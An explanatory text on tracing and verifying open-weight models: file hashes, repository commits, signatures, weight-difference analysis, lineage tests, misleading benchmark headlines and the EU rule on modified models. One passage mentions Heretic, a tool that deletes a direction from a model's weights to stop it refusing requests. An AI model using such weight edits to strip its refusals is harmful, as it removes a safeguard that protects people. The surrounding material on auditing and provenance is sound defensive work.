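A user who suspects a closed model has changed can only compare its answers with older ones. With an open-weight model, a tester can record exactly which files produced a score, and anyone can later check whether another copy matches. Five kinds of record help with this: file hashes, repository revisions, signatures, the base-model field on a model card, and bills of materials.

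### Hashes and revisions

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, called a hash. Hugging Face shows one for each weight file, calculated with SHA-256, a standard function that produces 64 hexadecimal digits. The words "hello" and "Hello" differ by a single bit in a computer's memory, but their SHA-256 hashes look unrelated, with the first beginning 2cf24dba and the second 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so if a downloaded file's hash matches a published one, the files are identical.

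Anyone who has a file can compute its hash without the developer's help, but they need a trusted hash to compare it with. A mismatch shows that something changed, but not how much or with what effect. Converting 16-bit weights to 32-bit numbers changes the hash, although every weight keeps its value. Splitting one weight file into two also produces new hashes without affecting the model's answers. Astra's edit of Qwen3.5-0.8B changes the hash too, but it multiplied the model's MATH-500 score in thinking mode by six.

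A tester who hashes only the weights won't notice a new chat template or new default settings, but a revision identifier covers those files too. Hugging Face keeps each model in a repository run by Git, a version-control system, which gives every saved change (a commit) a 40-digit identifier calculated from the files and their history. The large weight files are stored outside Git, but Git tracks a small pointer to each one that contains its SHA-256 hash. The commit identifier therefore specifies the exact weights, configuration, tokenizer, template and default settings.

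The software downloads the newest commit unless the user asks for a particular one, so the same model name can refer to different files in March and in November. A tester can avoid this by requesting a commit by its identifier and publishing that identifier with the score. Other people can repeat the test later only if the owner keeps the old commit. Owners can condense a repository's history or delete it altogether, as Marcoroni's makers did. Readers also have to trust that the tester ran the files from the published commit.

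### Signatures, model cards and bills of materials

A digital signature can show who made a file, which a hash can't. The publisher lists the files in a release with their hashes and signs the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key approved exactly those files. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. The method works only if publishers sign their releases and keep their private keys secret, and if users can reliably find out which public key belongs to whom.

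If Qwen signed Qwen3.5-0.8B, the Astra-edited version would fail the signature check, and so would a harmless copy with its weights split across two files. Takehi and colleagues could sign the edited version with their own key. Their signature would show that it came from them, but not that they had described the edit correctly.

The base-model field on a model card names the model's parent. Hugging Face uses it to draw family trees, and makers can label the relationship as a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantization. None of these labels fits a model made by editing weights directly or repeating layers. The field gives the parent's repository but not the commit, so it doesn't identify which version the maker used. Makers fill in the field themselves, so it records only what they chose to declare.

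Some makers explain more in the text of the card. Ng's card *RYS-XLarge*, published under the username dnhkng, names both calme-2.1-qwen2-72b and Qwen2-72B as ancestors and states that "No Weights were modified in this process!" It also says that the top four models on the leaderboard were "based on the RYS method", but a base-model field cannot record a borrowed method.

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the parts of a software product, with their names, versions, suppliers and often hashes. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, have fields for AI models, so a bill can list the base model, training datasets, licences and supporting software. CycloneDX can also record a component's ancestors and patches to them, which would suit a direct edit well. A host could also list its serving program. When Azure's old version of vLLM lowered gpt-oss-120b's score, the model's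 weight files may all have had the right hashes, but a bill listing the vLLM version would have pointed to the cause.

Bills of materials require the most cooperation of the five. Someone who merges two models can't list the datasets they were trained on unless the models' makers published that information. An error in one model's bill can also pass into the bills of all models derived from it.

On Hugging Face, these records are far from complete. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million models on the site and the family trees that connect them. They found that, from parent to child, model cards tend to get shorter and use more templates and automatically generated text. Documentation is therefore thinnest for models several modifications away from a well-known release, where readers need it most. In *Charting and Navigating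 Hugging Face's Model Atlas*, Horwitz and colleagues (2025) describe most of the site's models as poorly documented. Neither study counted signatures or bills of materials.

### What each change leaves in the files

A weight file consists of tensors, named blocks of numbers that are mostly weight matrices. The table compares a modified model with the one it came from (for the merge, with either parent):

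| Change | Hash of the weights | Original tensors that differ | Configuration | Parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct edit (Astra's) | Changes | 2 | Same | Same |
| Layer repetition with stored copies (RYS-XLarge) | Changes | None, but 84 copies added | 87 layers instead of 80 | 78 billion instead of 72 billion |
| Layer repetition by the software while the model runs | Same | None | Usually the same | Same |
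| Merge (average of two fine-tunes) | Changes | Nearly all | Usually the same | Same |
| Quantization to 4 bits | Changes | Nearly all matrices | Usually gains a section on number formats | Same, but software may miscount |
| Settings change in the request | Same | None | Same | Same |

Matching tensors by name can mislead when comparing RYS-XLarge with its 80-layer parent. Each layer has 12 tensors, and three more hold the embedding, the final normalisation and the output matrix, so the parent has 963 tensors and RYS-XLarge, with seven extra layers, has 1,047. The extra layers are copies of layers 45 to 51 in positions 52 to 58, which moves the original layers 52 to 79 to positions 59 to 86. A program that matches tensors by name would compare the original layer 52 with a copy of layer 45, and would report that 28 of the 80 original layers had changed. A program that hashes each tensor separately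 and looks for matches anywhere in the file finds all 963 originals intact.

Parameter counts can also be misleading, because a quantized file often packs eight 4-bit weights into one 32-bit number. One of Qwen3.5-0.8B's MLP output matrices has 3,670,016 weights, which would take up 458,752 packed numbers, plus 28,672 scales if each block of 128 weights has its own. A program that counts stored numbers would report about an eighth of the actual number of weights.

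A settings change can leave every file identical. Qwen's sample code turns thinking on with a single value in the request to the server. Changing that value can move the unedited model's MATH-500 score by about 40 points, so even the correct commit identifier may not be enough to determine the score. If a maker instead changes the default temperature in the repository, the settings file gets a new hash and the repository gets a new commit, but the weights keep their old hash.

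### Comparing checkpoints tensor by tensor

When the hashes differ, subtracting the original weights from the modified ones shows what changed. Here is a small example, with two rows and three columns:

| | Row 1 | Row 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, W | 2, 1, 0 | 1, 3, 1 |
| Edited, W′ | −4, 1, 3 | −7, 3, 5 |
| Difference, D = W′ − W | −6, 0, 3 | −8, 0, 4 |

The edited matrix looks ordinary by itself, but the second column of the difference is zero, so the edit left that neuron unchanged. The other columns, (−6, −8) and (3, 4), are −10 and 5 times the vector u = (0.6, 0.8), so the whole difference equals uvᵀ with v = (−10, 0, 5). This is the kind of rank-one edit Astra made.

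Real matrices are too big to check by eye. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, splits D into rank-one pieces and orders them by size. An exact rank-one edit gives a single piece. Syed found a single piece, apart from small rounding errors, for each of the two matrices that Astra edited.

Other modifications leave different patterns in the weights. Merging a LoRA adapter adds a low-rank matrix to each weight matrix it targets, with a rank no higher than the one chosen for the adapter. Full fine-tuning usually makes small changes to nearly every matrix, in many directions. Rounding during quantization moves each weight by at most half of its block's scale, a limit the other changes don't have.

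The pattern doesn't show what an edit is for. Goedecke, whom Novaknown quotes, compared Astra's method to Heretic, a free tool that deletes a direction from a model's weights to stop it refusing requests. An auditor who found a rank-one change could not tell from its form whether it removed loops or refusals. The searches by Hu and colleagues showed that the size of a change is no better a guide to its effect. The auditor has to run both models to learn the effect.

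### The "sixfold" gain in mathematics

Public claims often leave out even information their writers had. On the day Takehi and colleagues published the Qwen edit, Franzen wrote in VentureBeat that it had raised the model's mathematics score "roughly sixfold". Novaknown lists later headlines with the words "sixfold" and "6× Better at Math".

The arithmetic is right for one comparison. In thinking mode, with a limit of 32,768 tokens, the MATH-500 score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, a ratio of 6.1. The same experiment gives a ratio of 4.9 on GSM8K, another mathematics benchmark. In Coletti's replication, the ratio is 1.1 if each model runs in its better mode and 0.95 if both run with thinking off, the default.

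Ratios also exaggerate gains from scores near zero. Adding 40 points to a score of 7.9% multiplies it by six, while adding 40 points to 45.8% less than doubles it.

The articles and posts were more careful than the headlines. Franzen reported how many answers hit the token limit and explained that the gain came mainly from correcting repetitive reasoning. He also reported that the search for this small edit took 80 Python runs and 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours of waiting during an outage. Takehi and colleagues mention the loops in their opening summary and note that both scores come from "the same sampling settings". But they don't give the settings there or mention that thinking was on, and how impressive the result is depends on both.

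Some corrections also went too far. Novaknown writes that anyone who downloaded the edit "got a slightly worse model", but that is true only with thinking off. It also says Qwen recommends thinking off. That mode is Qwen's default, but Qwen recommends settings for both modes. Novaknown's table gives the unedited model's score with thinking off as 44.0%, which is the bottom of a range that goes up to 51.7%.

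### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

In the Qwen case, everyone was discussing the same two checkpoints. But when Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, in April 2025, it cited a score that belonged to another version. That version's rating of 1,417 put Maverick second on LMArena, a public leaderboard where users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

The model behind that rating was an "experimental chat version" that Meta had optimised for conversation and did not release. Meta used those words in its announcement, but a reader could easily assume the leaderboard version was the one available to download. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and it tightened its own submission rules. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it to the leaderboard.

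The rating reflected a real preference for the experimental model's answers. Those answers tended to be long, chatty and full of emojis, which may have won votes without making them more useful. The rating did not measure the model that developers could download.

Only Meta could have supplied the hashes needed to expose the mismatch, because voters see only text and a leaderboard that reaches a model through its developer's server has no weight files to hash. If Meta had published hashes for the checkpoint it submitted, anyone could have seen that they matched none of the released files. The entry's full name, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was a clue, and repeating it next to the rating would have prevented much of the confusion.

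### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

A score can also mislead when the model is the same and only the harness differs. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe it in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. At each step the model receives a 64 × 64 grid of colours and a list of legal actions, and it has to discover the rules and the goal for itself. The score compares the number of actions the model takes with the number people need when they first play. A score of 100% means the model finished every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

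ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists results that each come from one of two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work.

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% on the standard harness, as Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports. Other models show similar gaps:

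| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which gives one score per model and doesn't list the harness. It is presumably an adapter score, since Faisal gives 81.2% with the standard harness. If so, GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first with the adapter and Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first without it.

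The same column on that page lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6, a standard-harness score, and 99.95% for GPT-6, an adapter score. Comparing the two gives an improvement of 92 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that this comparison spread widely when GPT-6 Astra came out, including in TNW's own coverage. The improvement on the standard harness was still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%. The opening summary of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% score without naming a harness. Some outlets were clearer, such as EconoTimes (2026), which included both scores and the reason they differ in a headline.

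Even that pair of scores mixes two levels of reasoning effort. These are some of the results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, with the cost of each run to the nearest hundred dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,100) | 98.6% ($17,300) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,700) | 99.9% ($18,800) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,100) | 98.4% ($19,300) |

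At maximum reasoning effort, the model scored 36 points higher with the adapter than on the standard harness. At medium effort, the gap was 60 points. More effort raised scores a great deal on the standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter, where the model scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none, according to TNW. Higher effort also lowered the cost, because the model needed fewer actions to solve each game.

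#### Why the harness matters so much

OpenAI had examined the problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of deleting them, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), gives the increase as 188%, which is the 25-point gain divided by the starting score.

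That starting score of 13.33% and the leaderboard's 7.78% both come from the official harness, but Zeng and colleagues explain that the first was measured on the public set of games and the second on a semi-private set. Anyone citing a score therefore has to name the set of problems as well as the benchmark.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores avoid provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the model together with the software around it. A developer who will use the retained-reasoning feature learns more from the adapter score. The standard harness is better for isolating differences between models because it gives them all the same kind of memory, but it disadvantages models that rely on rereading their own reasoning. Publishing both scores, as ARC Prize did for GPT-6 Astra, serves both purposes.

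Zeng and colleagues used a harness called Schema, in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against what happens in the game and uses it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public set, 82 points more than on the official harness, with no change to its weights. Part of the gain may come from selection, because the researchers reran any game with a score below 80 at a higher effort setting and kept the better result.

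### What a claim has to name

For a reader to repeat a test or compare its result with another, a claim about a modified model has to name eight things. The right-hand column fills them in for the Qwen edit:

| Item | For the Qwen edit |
|---|---|
| Revision | Commit identifiers for Qwen3.5-0.8B and for the edited version |
| Modification | Rank-one changes to two MLP output matrices, in layers 15 and 19; 131,072 weights |
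| Settings | Thinking on, temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95, presence penalty 1.5 |
| Token limit | 32,768 |
| Harness | MATH-500, all 500 problems, with a grader that accepts some unfinished answers |
| Baseline | Unedited model under the same settings, and again with thinking off |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval for each difference |
| Date | Published on 2 November 2026 |

Maier praises Takehi and colleagues for releasing the complete logs of every experiment they reported, which let readers recover most of these details. For a closed model, the closest equivalent to a revision is a dated model name plus the test date.

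The uncertainty can be estimated without the results for each problem. The gain was 40.2 points over 500 problems, and the difference on any one problem lies between −1 and 1. The standard error can't exceed √[(1 − 0.402²)/499] = 0.041, so a 95% interval extends at most about eight points either way. The interval is probably narrower, but even this one rules out chance as the explanation. Smaller effects are harder to distinguish from chance, and Novaknown notes that Astra described its own gain of less than one point on Gemma 3 270M as "not established".

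Franzen's headline on the Qwen edit described it as "boosting math performance". A headline of similar length could be accurate:

> GPT-6 Astra's edit stops many of a small Qwen model's reasoning loops, but its default mode gets no better at maths

The opening of the article could then give the numbers:

Researchers at MIT reported on 2 November 2026 that editing 131,072 weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B raised its MATH-500 score in thinking mode from 7.9% to 48.1%. Both tests used a temperature of 0.6 and a limit of 32,768 tokens, and the share of answers that hit the limit fell from 93.0% to 33.1%. With thinking off, which is the default, a separate replication measured 45.8% before the edit and 43.6% after, a loss of 2.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 4.3).

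The commit identifiers, remaining settings and grading rule would fit in a note below the article.

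## Inferring what a model was made from

Suppose a company says it trained model B from scratch, but the developers of model A suspect that B is a fine-tuned copy of A. The usual records don't show whether B came from A, because B's maker left the base-model field empty and fine-tuning would have changed the hash of every weight file. An investigator can still look for traces of A in B's output or, if B's files are public, in its weights.

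A test of whether one model was made from another has to recognise a copy despite changes such as fine-tuning. By contrast, Gao and colleagues' test of what a host serves should fail a fine-tuned copy, because its answers differ from the original's.

### Comparing what the models write

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, describe a test that only requires sending prompts to the models. It has five steps:

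1. Choose prompts. The researchers had five commercial language models write unfinished sentences of five to twenty words, such as "The surgeon prepared the instruments for a delicate". They avoided sentences with an obvious next word, which almost any model would complete in the same way.
2. Record each model's most likely next token for every prompt.
3. Measure agreement, the share of prompts on which B and A choose the same token.
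4. Set a baseline. The tester also measures B's agreement with control models, which do similar work but are not ancestors of B.
5. Test whether B agrees with A significantly more often than with every control, correcting for the number of comparisons.

The last step uses a z-test to calculate a p-value for each control. This is the probability of a lead at least as large as A's if B really agreed equally often with A and the control. The Holm–Bonferroni correction then sets a separate limit for each p-value. With four controls, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/4, the next at most 0.05/3, then 0.05/2 and 0.05.

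Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the tester uses 1,000 prompts:

| Model | Same next token as B | p-value for A's lead | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (suspected parent) | 52.0% | | |
| Control 1 | 47.8% | 0.030 | 0.050 |
| Control 2 | 47.7% | 0.027 | 0.025 |
| Control 3 | 39.0% | below 0.001 | 0.017 |
| Control 4 | 33.0% | below 0.001 | 0.0125 |

A agrees with B more often than any control does, and all four p-values are below 0.05. But the p-value for control 2 is above its limit, so the tester can't conclude that B descends from A. If the percentages stayed the same with 3,000 prompts, the two larger p-values would fall below 0.001 and A would pass. A negative result may therefore just mean that the tester used too few prompts.

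The correction is stricter than necessary. Extra comparisons raise the risk of a false alarm when one success is enough, but here A has to beat every control. The z-test also treats the percentages as independent, although they come from the same prompts. A paired test would probably detect smaller differences.

#### How accurate the test is

Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on two collections of models from Hugging Face. The collections contain over 600 models in total, each with between 30 million and four billion weights. The first has ten pretrained models of one to four billion weights and ten fine-tunes of each. The second has smaller models: 57 pretrained ones, 383 derived from them and 148 with no known relatives. No suspected parent was named in advance, so the test had to pick the parent from all the pretrained models.

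Precision is the share of the test's claims that are right, and recall is the share of real parent–child pairs it finds:

| Prompts | Larger models: precision | Larger models: recall | Smaller models: precision | Smaller models: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Nikolić and colleagues report precision of 90–95% and recall of 80–90% with 3,000 prompts. They achieved similar accuracy with 500 prompts by choosing ones on which the known models tend to disagree.

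Using more prompts identifies more real descendants but lowers precision. With enough prompts, the test detects even slight similarities, some of which come from similar training data instead of shared ancestry. For example, the medium and large versions of GPT-2 produced the same token on 64% of prompts, while the average for pairs of pretrained models in that collection was 33%. A significant result shows that B resembles A more than it resembles the controls, which can happen even if B does not descend from A.

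The choice of controls therefore matters a great deal. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the more varied smaller ones. A coding model needs other coding models as controls, because it will agree with almost any of them more than with a general chatbot.

Precision was close to 100% when the tester named one suspected parent in advance. But the researchers picked the false suspects at random, whereas in a real dispute people suspect a model because it seems similar to the one being tested. False alarms are probably more common in real disputes.

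The answer key for both collections came largely from the base-model field, with names, descriptions and similar weights also used for the smaller models. The results therefore mostly describe models whose makers declared a parent. Nikolić and colleagues also assume that nobody has altered a model to avoid detection.

### Returning a set of ancestors

A merged model has at least two parents, so a test designed to identify a single parent can fail. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone averages models A and C to make B. B agrees with A on 58% of 3,000 prompts, with C on 57% and with every unrelated model on about 35%. Both parents stand out from the rest, but A's lead over C has a p-value of about 0.22. If both are in the comparison, the test of Nikolić and colleagues therefore identifies no parent.

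Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, published a method in February 2026 that returns a set of ancestors, which may be empty. It starts with a pool of candidates and measures each one's distance from B on every prompt. The distance can be 0 if the next tokens match and 1 if they don't, or it can reflect how different the two outputs are in meaning. For each candidate i, the method then calculates:

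tᵢ = (average distance of candidate i − average distance of the whole pool) / standard error of this difference

The candidate with the lowest t is the closest to B. To check whether it is unusually close, the software shuffles the distances among the candidates, separately for each prompt, which removes any consistent difference between candidates. It records the lowest t after each shuffle. If at most 5% of the shuffles give a value as low as the real one, the software adds the closest candidate to the set of ancestors and removes it from the pool. It then repeats the test on the remaining candidates until none is unusually close.

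In the invented example, A would join the set first. C would then be the closest remaining candidate and would join next. The others all have similar distances, so the procedure would stop with a set of two.

#### What it found on 455 models

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 455 models with between 135 million and about three billion weights. Of these, 377 were derived from other models, and 118 had at least two known generations of ancestors. When two ancestors were hidden among 50 candidates, the method found both in 96% of cases, against a target of 95%, and returned 2.1 models on average.

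Merges are one of the paper's main reasons for returning sets, but the benchmark contains only chains of fine-tuning, such as a parent and a grandparent. Merges could be easier because two equal parents should leave similar traces, whereas a grandparent's trace is weaker than a parent's. They could also be harder because someone investigating a merge may have to choose among dozens of fine-tunes of the same base, while the benchmark's unrelated candidates were drawn at random.

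The guarantee in the title, that the set will contain all true ancestors with at least the chosen confidence, holds only as the number of prompts grows without limit. The proof also defines the true ancestors as the candidates that share the smallest average distance from B. A parent and a grandparent are usually at different distances, and Qiu and colleagues found that similarity falls with each generation. For chains of ancestors, the 96% is therefore better evidence than the theorem.

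The main experiments used 100,000 prompts per model, compared with 3,000 in the earlier study. Results levelled off at between 15,000 and 70,000 prompts, depending on the number of ancestors. Generating more than 114,000 prompts cost about $22.

Qiu and colleagues also propose using the first p-value as a "non-infringement score". It averaged above 0.85 when the pool contained no ancestor and close to zero when it did. But a high p-value only shows that no candidate stood out. The real parent may be missing from the pool, or the tester may have used too few prompts to detect it.

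### Comparing the weights

When both models' weights are public, a tester can compare the matrices directly. *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that does this in less than 30 seconds on a gaming graphics card, without running either model.

The method first compares the embedding matrices, using only the tokens in both vocabularies. It matches each position in A's vectors with the most similar position in B's, since two files can store equivalent networks with these positions in different orders. It then uses this matching to compare the query and key matrices, which determine the earlier tokens that each attention head draws on.

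For each of these matrices, the software calculates the dot product of every row with every other row. This gives a table K for model A and a table L for model B. A simplified version of the similarity score is:

similarity = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

For example, the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) form a different matrix from the rows (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (−1, 1). In both matrices, however, the first two rows have a dot product of 0, and each has a dot product of 1 with the third. The full tables of dot products match, so the similarity is 1. The actual method, centred kernel alignment, also adjusts for averages and for the size of the matrices. The final score is the average over all layers.

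Zeng and colleagues tested 60 related pairs and 90 unrelated ones. The table shows some of the scores. Those marked "about" follow from the standardised scores in the paper:

| Model | How its makers derived it | Similarity to its ancestor |
|---|---|---|
| WizardMath-7B | Fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B for mathematics | 99.99% |
| Sheared LLaMA 1.3B | Pruned from Llama 2 7B, then trained further | about 84% |
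| Qwen1.5-MoE | Enlarged from Qwen-1.8B into a mixture of experts | about 49% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Trained on 5.5 trillion more tokens | about 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Pruned from an 8B Llama model | about 30% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Pruned from an 8B Llama model | about 4% |
| Most similar unrelated pair | | 1.5% |

Every related pair scored higher than every unrelated pair. Ordinary fine-tuning barely affects the score, while heavy pruning and very long training lower it sharply. However, the gap between the two groups, from 1.5% to 4%, is narrow, and the tests included only ten pruned models. It would be hard to tell whether a new pair that scored 2.5% was related.

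Some other methods produce far more false alarms. REEF runs texts through two models and compares their internal vectors. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, it gave unrelated pairs average scores of 42% and 47%, and gave some pairs more than 95%. The vectors may look alike because the models learned from similar texts. Other weight comparisons can miss real descendants. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that scores on two older measures dropped clearly for some fine-tuned models.

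#### Added and removed layers

*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) compares models layer by layer, since a score for the whole model doesn't show which layers came from where. The method finds the rotation that best aligns the two models' embedding matrices, then calculates how likely such a close match would be if the models had started from independent random weights. It repeats the comparison for each pair of layers.

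They tried this on SOLAR-10.7B, a 48-layer model whose developers combined the first 24 layers of the 32-layer Mistral 7B, followed by its last 24, and trained the result further. The method correctly identified this arrangement. For Llama 3.2 1B, it matched the 16 layers to the first six layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the last three and every third layer in between.

Hashing can find the copied layers in RYS-XLarge but not in SOLAR, because further training changed SOLAR's copies. Hashing could also show whether calme-3.2-instruct-78b repeats the same block of layers as RYS-XLarge, which isn't stated on the calme model page.

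#### Merges

Zeng and colleagues' 60 pairs have no category for merges, but other studies have tested them, including *AttnDiff* (2026), which presents a method based on attention patterns. A merged model's family should usually be easy to recognise, since an average of several fine-tunes stays close to their common base.

Identifying the particular parents is harder. Many fine-tunes of Llama 2 7B score above 99.9% against it, so a merge of any two would probably look much the same. Zhang and Goldstein write that their method can't yet show which of two related models is closer to a third.

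If the base and the suspected parents are available, an auditor can check whether the merged model's change from the base is a weighted sum of the parents' task vectors, as it should be after a linear merge. Take the task vectors (4, 1, −3, 0) and (2, 0, 5, −1) from the earlier merging example, and suppose a merged model differs from the base by (3, 0.5, 1, −0.5). Only the first parent changes the second position and only the second parent changes the fourth, so both weights must be 0.5. These weights also match the other two positions. With billions of positions and only two unknown weights, a good fit would be strong evidence of such a merge. Merges made with TIES or DARE would fit less well, because these methods change some entries separately.

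### The dispute over Pangu Pro MoE

In 2025 Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model that, according to its documentation, was trained on 13 trillion tokens. In July, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) accused the company of deriving the model from Qwen2.5-14B by upcycling. Upcycling means enlarging an ordinary model into a mixture of experts, usually by copying its MLPs to make the experts, and then training it further.

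The accusation rested on how widely the weights are spread. Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the attention matrices in each layer and found that Pangu's pattern across layers closely resembled Qwen's. The same was true of the MLP weights. The researchers called the chance of such a match arising independently "extremely low".

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed the model, denied the accusation that month. It said it had not built Pangu Pro MoE by further training another company's model and had followed the licences of the open-source code it used.

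Similar standard deviations are weaker evidence than matching weights. The lists (1, −1, 2, −2) and (2, 1, −2, −1) have the same standard deviation, although no number is in the same place. Two teams that use similar architectures and training methods might produce similar patterns without sharing any weights. For the MLPs, Yoon and colleagues treated the differences between two Qwen models as the normal amount of variation, but one pair can't show how often unrelated models look alike.

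Later tests of the method gave mixed results. Using a cut-off that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs, Zeng and colleagues found that the method detected 75% of related pairs. It detected eight of ten upcycled models but only three of ten that had gone through long further training. Zhang and Goldstein report that it detected 99% of related pairs on a different benchmark at the same false-alarm rate.

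Even a 1% false-match rate can mislead if an investigator compares a suspect with many models. With 50 unrelated models, the chance of at least one false match is about 39%. The reliability of a match also depends on how many of the accused models are copies. If one in ten is a copy, and the method catches 75% of copies, about 89% of the models it flags will be copies. That may justify a closer look at a flagged model, but about one in nine accusations would be false.

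Both companies published their weights, so comparing the matrices themselves could provide better evidence. Zhang and Goldstein included Pangu Pro MoE in a comparison of 25 models and listed it among "models of unclear origin". They add that their method is not meant for making direct accusations.

Unusual knowledge can also be persuasive evidence of a model's origin. In 2024 a GitHub user accused the Llama3-V project of copying a MiniCPM model. Zhang and Goldstein describe how testers asked about rare oracle bone inscriptions, an ancient form of Chinese writing, and checked the answers for the matching modern characters. Two independently trained models are unlikely to share this ability unless both learned from the same rare data.

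Proof that Pangu started from Qwen's weights would contradict Huawei's account of how it made the model, but would not show how much of the model's ability came from Qwen rather than from Huawei's own training.

### Descent is not equal capability

Researchers design tests of a model's origin to give the same answer after fine-tuning, pruning or long further training, so they are poor at showing whether a small change has altered what a model can do. For example, WizardMath's similarity to Llama 2 is 99.99%, although its makers fine-tuned it to be better at mathematics.

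Zhang and Goldstein provide a more extreme example. They added random noise to the embedding matrices of two models and measured both their lineage score, which has a maximum of 1, and their accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%:

| Noise, relative to the typical size of a weight | Llama 3.2 3B: lineage score | Llama 3.2 3B: MMLU | Qwen3-0.6B: lineage score | Qwen3-0.6B: MMLU |
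|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 54.1% | 1 | 50.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.9993 | 51.3% | 0.9998 | 40.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.992 | 26.0% | 0.998 | 27.1% |

With the most noise shown here, both models did little better than guessing, but their lineage scores stayed above 0.99. Zhang and Goldstein consider this a strength because the method still recognises a badly damaged copy. But the high scores do not mean that the damaged models were almost as good as the originals.

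Some of these methods would not detect Astra's edit of Qwen3.5-0.8B. Zeng and colleagues' method, for example, uses only the embedding, query and key matrices, which the edit did not change. It would find no difference between the edited model and the original, even though their scores in thinking mode differ greatly.

Some tests detect a signal that comes from a model's random starting weights rather than its training. Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models, using two sets of starting weights and two sets of training texts. Their method matched the models that shared starting weights and found no relationship between models that shared only training texts. In *SeedPrints*, Tong and colleagues report a fingerprint that is present in the random starting weights and persists through training.

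Tests based on outputs measure only a narrow part of a model's behaviour. The next token after a short unfinished sentence is weak evidence of whether a model will finish a long proof or refuse a harmful request. The edited Qwen model would probably still agree with the original on most such prompts, because the edit mainly matters when the model is in a loop. Low agreement isn't evidence of lost ability either, since a model fine-tuned to write in another style may choose different words and still solve the same problems.

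Knowing a model's ancestry can still show whether to test it for inflated scores. A reliable ancestry test could have helped Hugging Face staff find undeclared descendants of the contaminated model Turdus. To learn how much of Turdus's score inflation each had inherited, staff would then have had to run the models on questions that Turdus had not been trained on.

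## When a modified model needs a new review

Before releasing a model, a developer usually measures what it can do and whether it could help someone cause serious harm. If somebody later edits the weights, merges the model with another or repeats some of its layers, those measurements may no longer hold. Nobody could retest every modified copy, since Hugging Face alone hosts well over a million models. A workable rule therefore needs a trigger (a condition that makes a new review due) and someone who must do the review.

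### The European Union's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act regulates providers of general-purpose AI models. A provider is roughly whoever develops a model and puts it on the European market under their own name. Providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also evaluate them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. Open-source releases without systemic risk are exempt from some of the documentation requirements.

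The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of a significant difference is that the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

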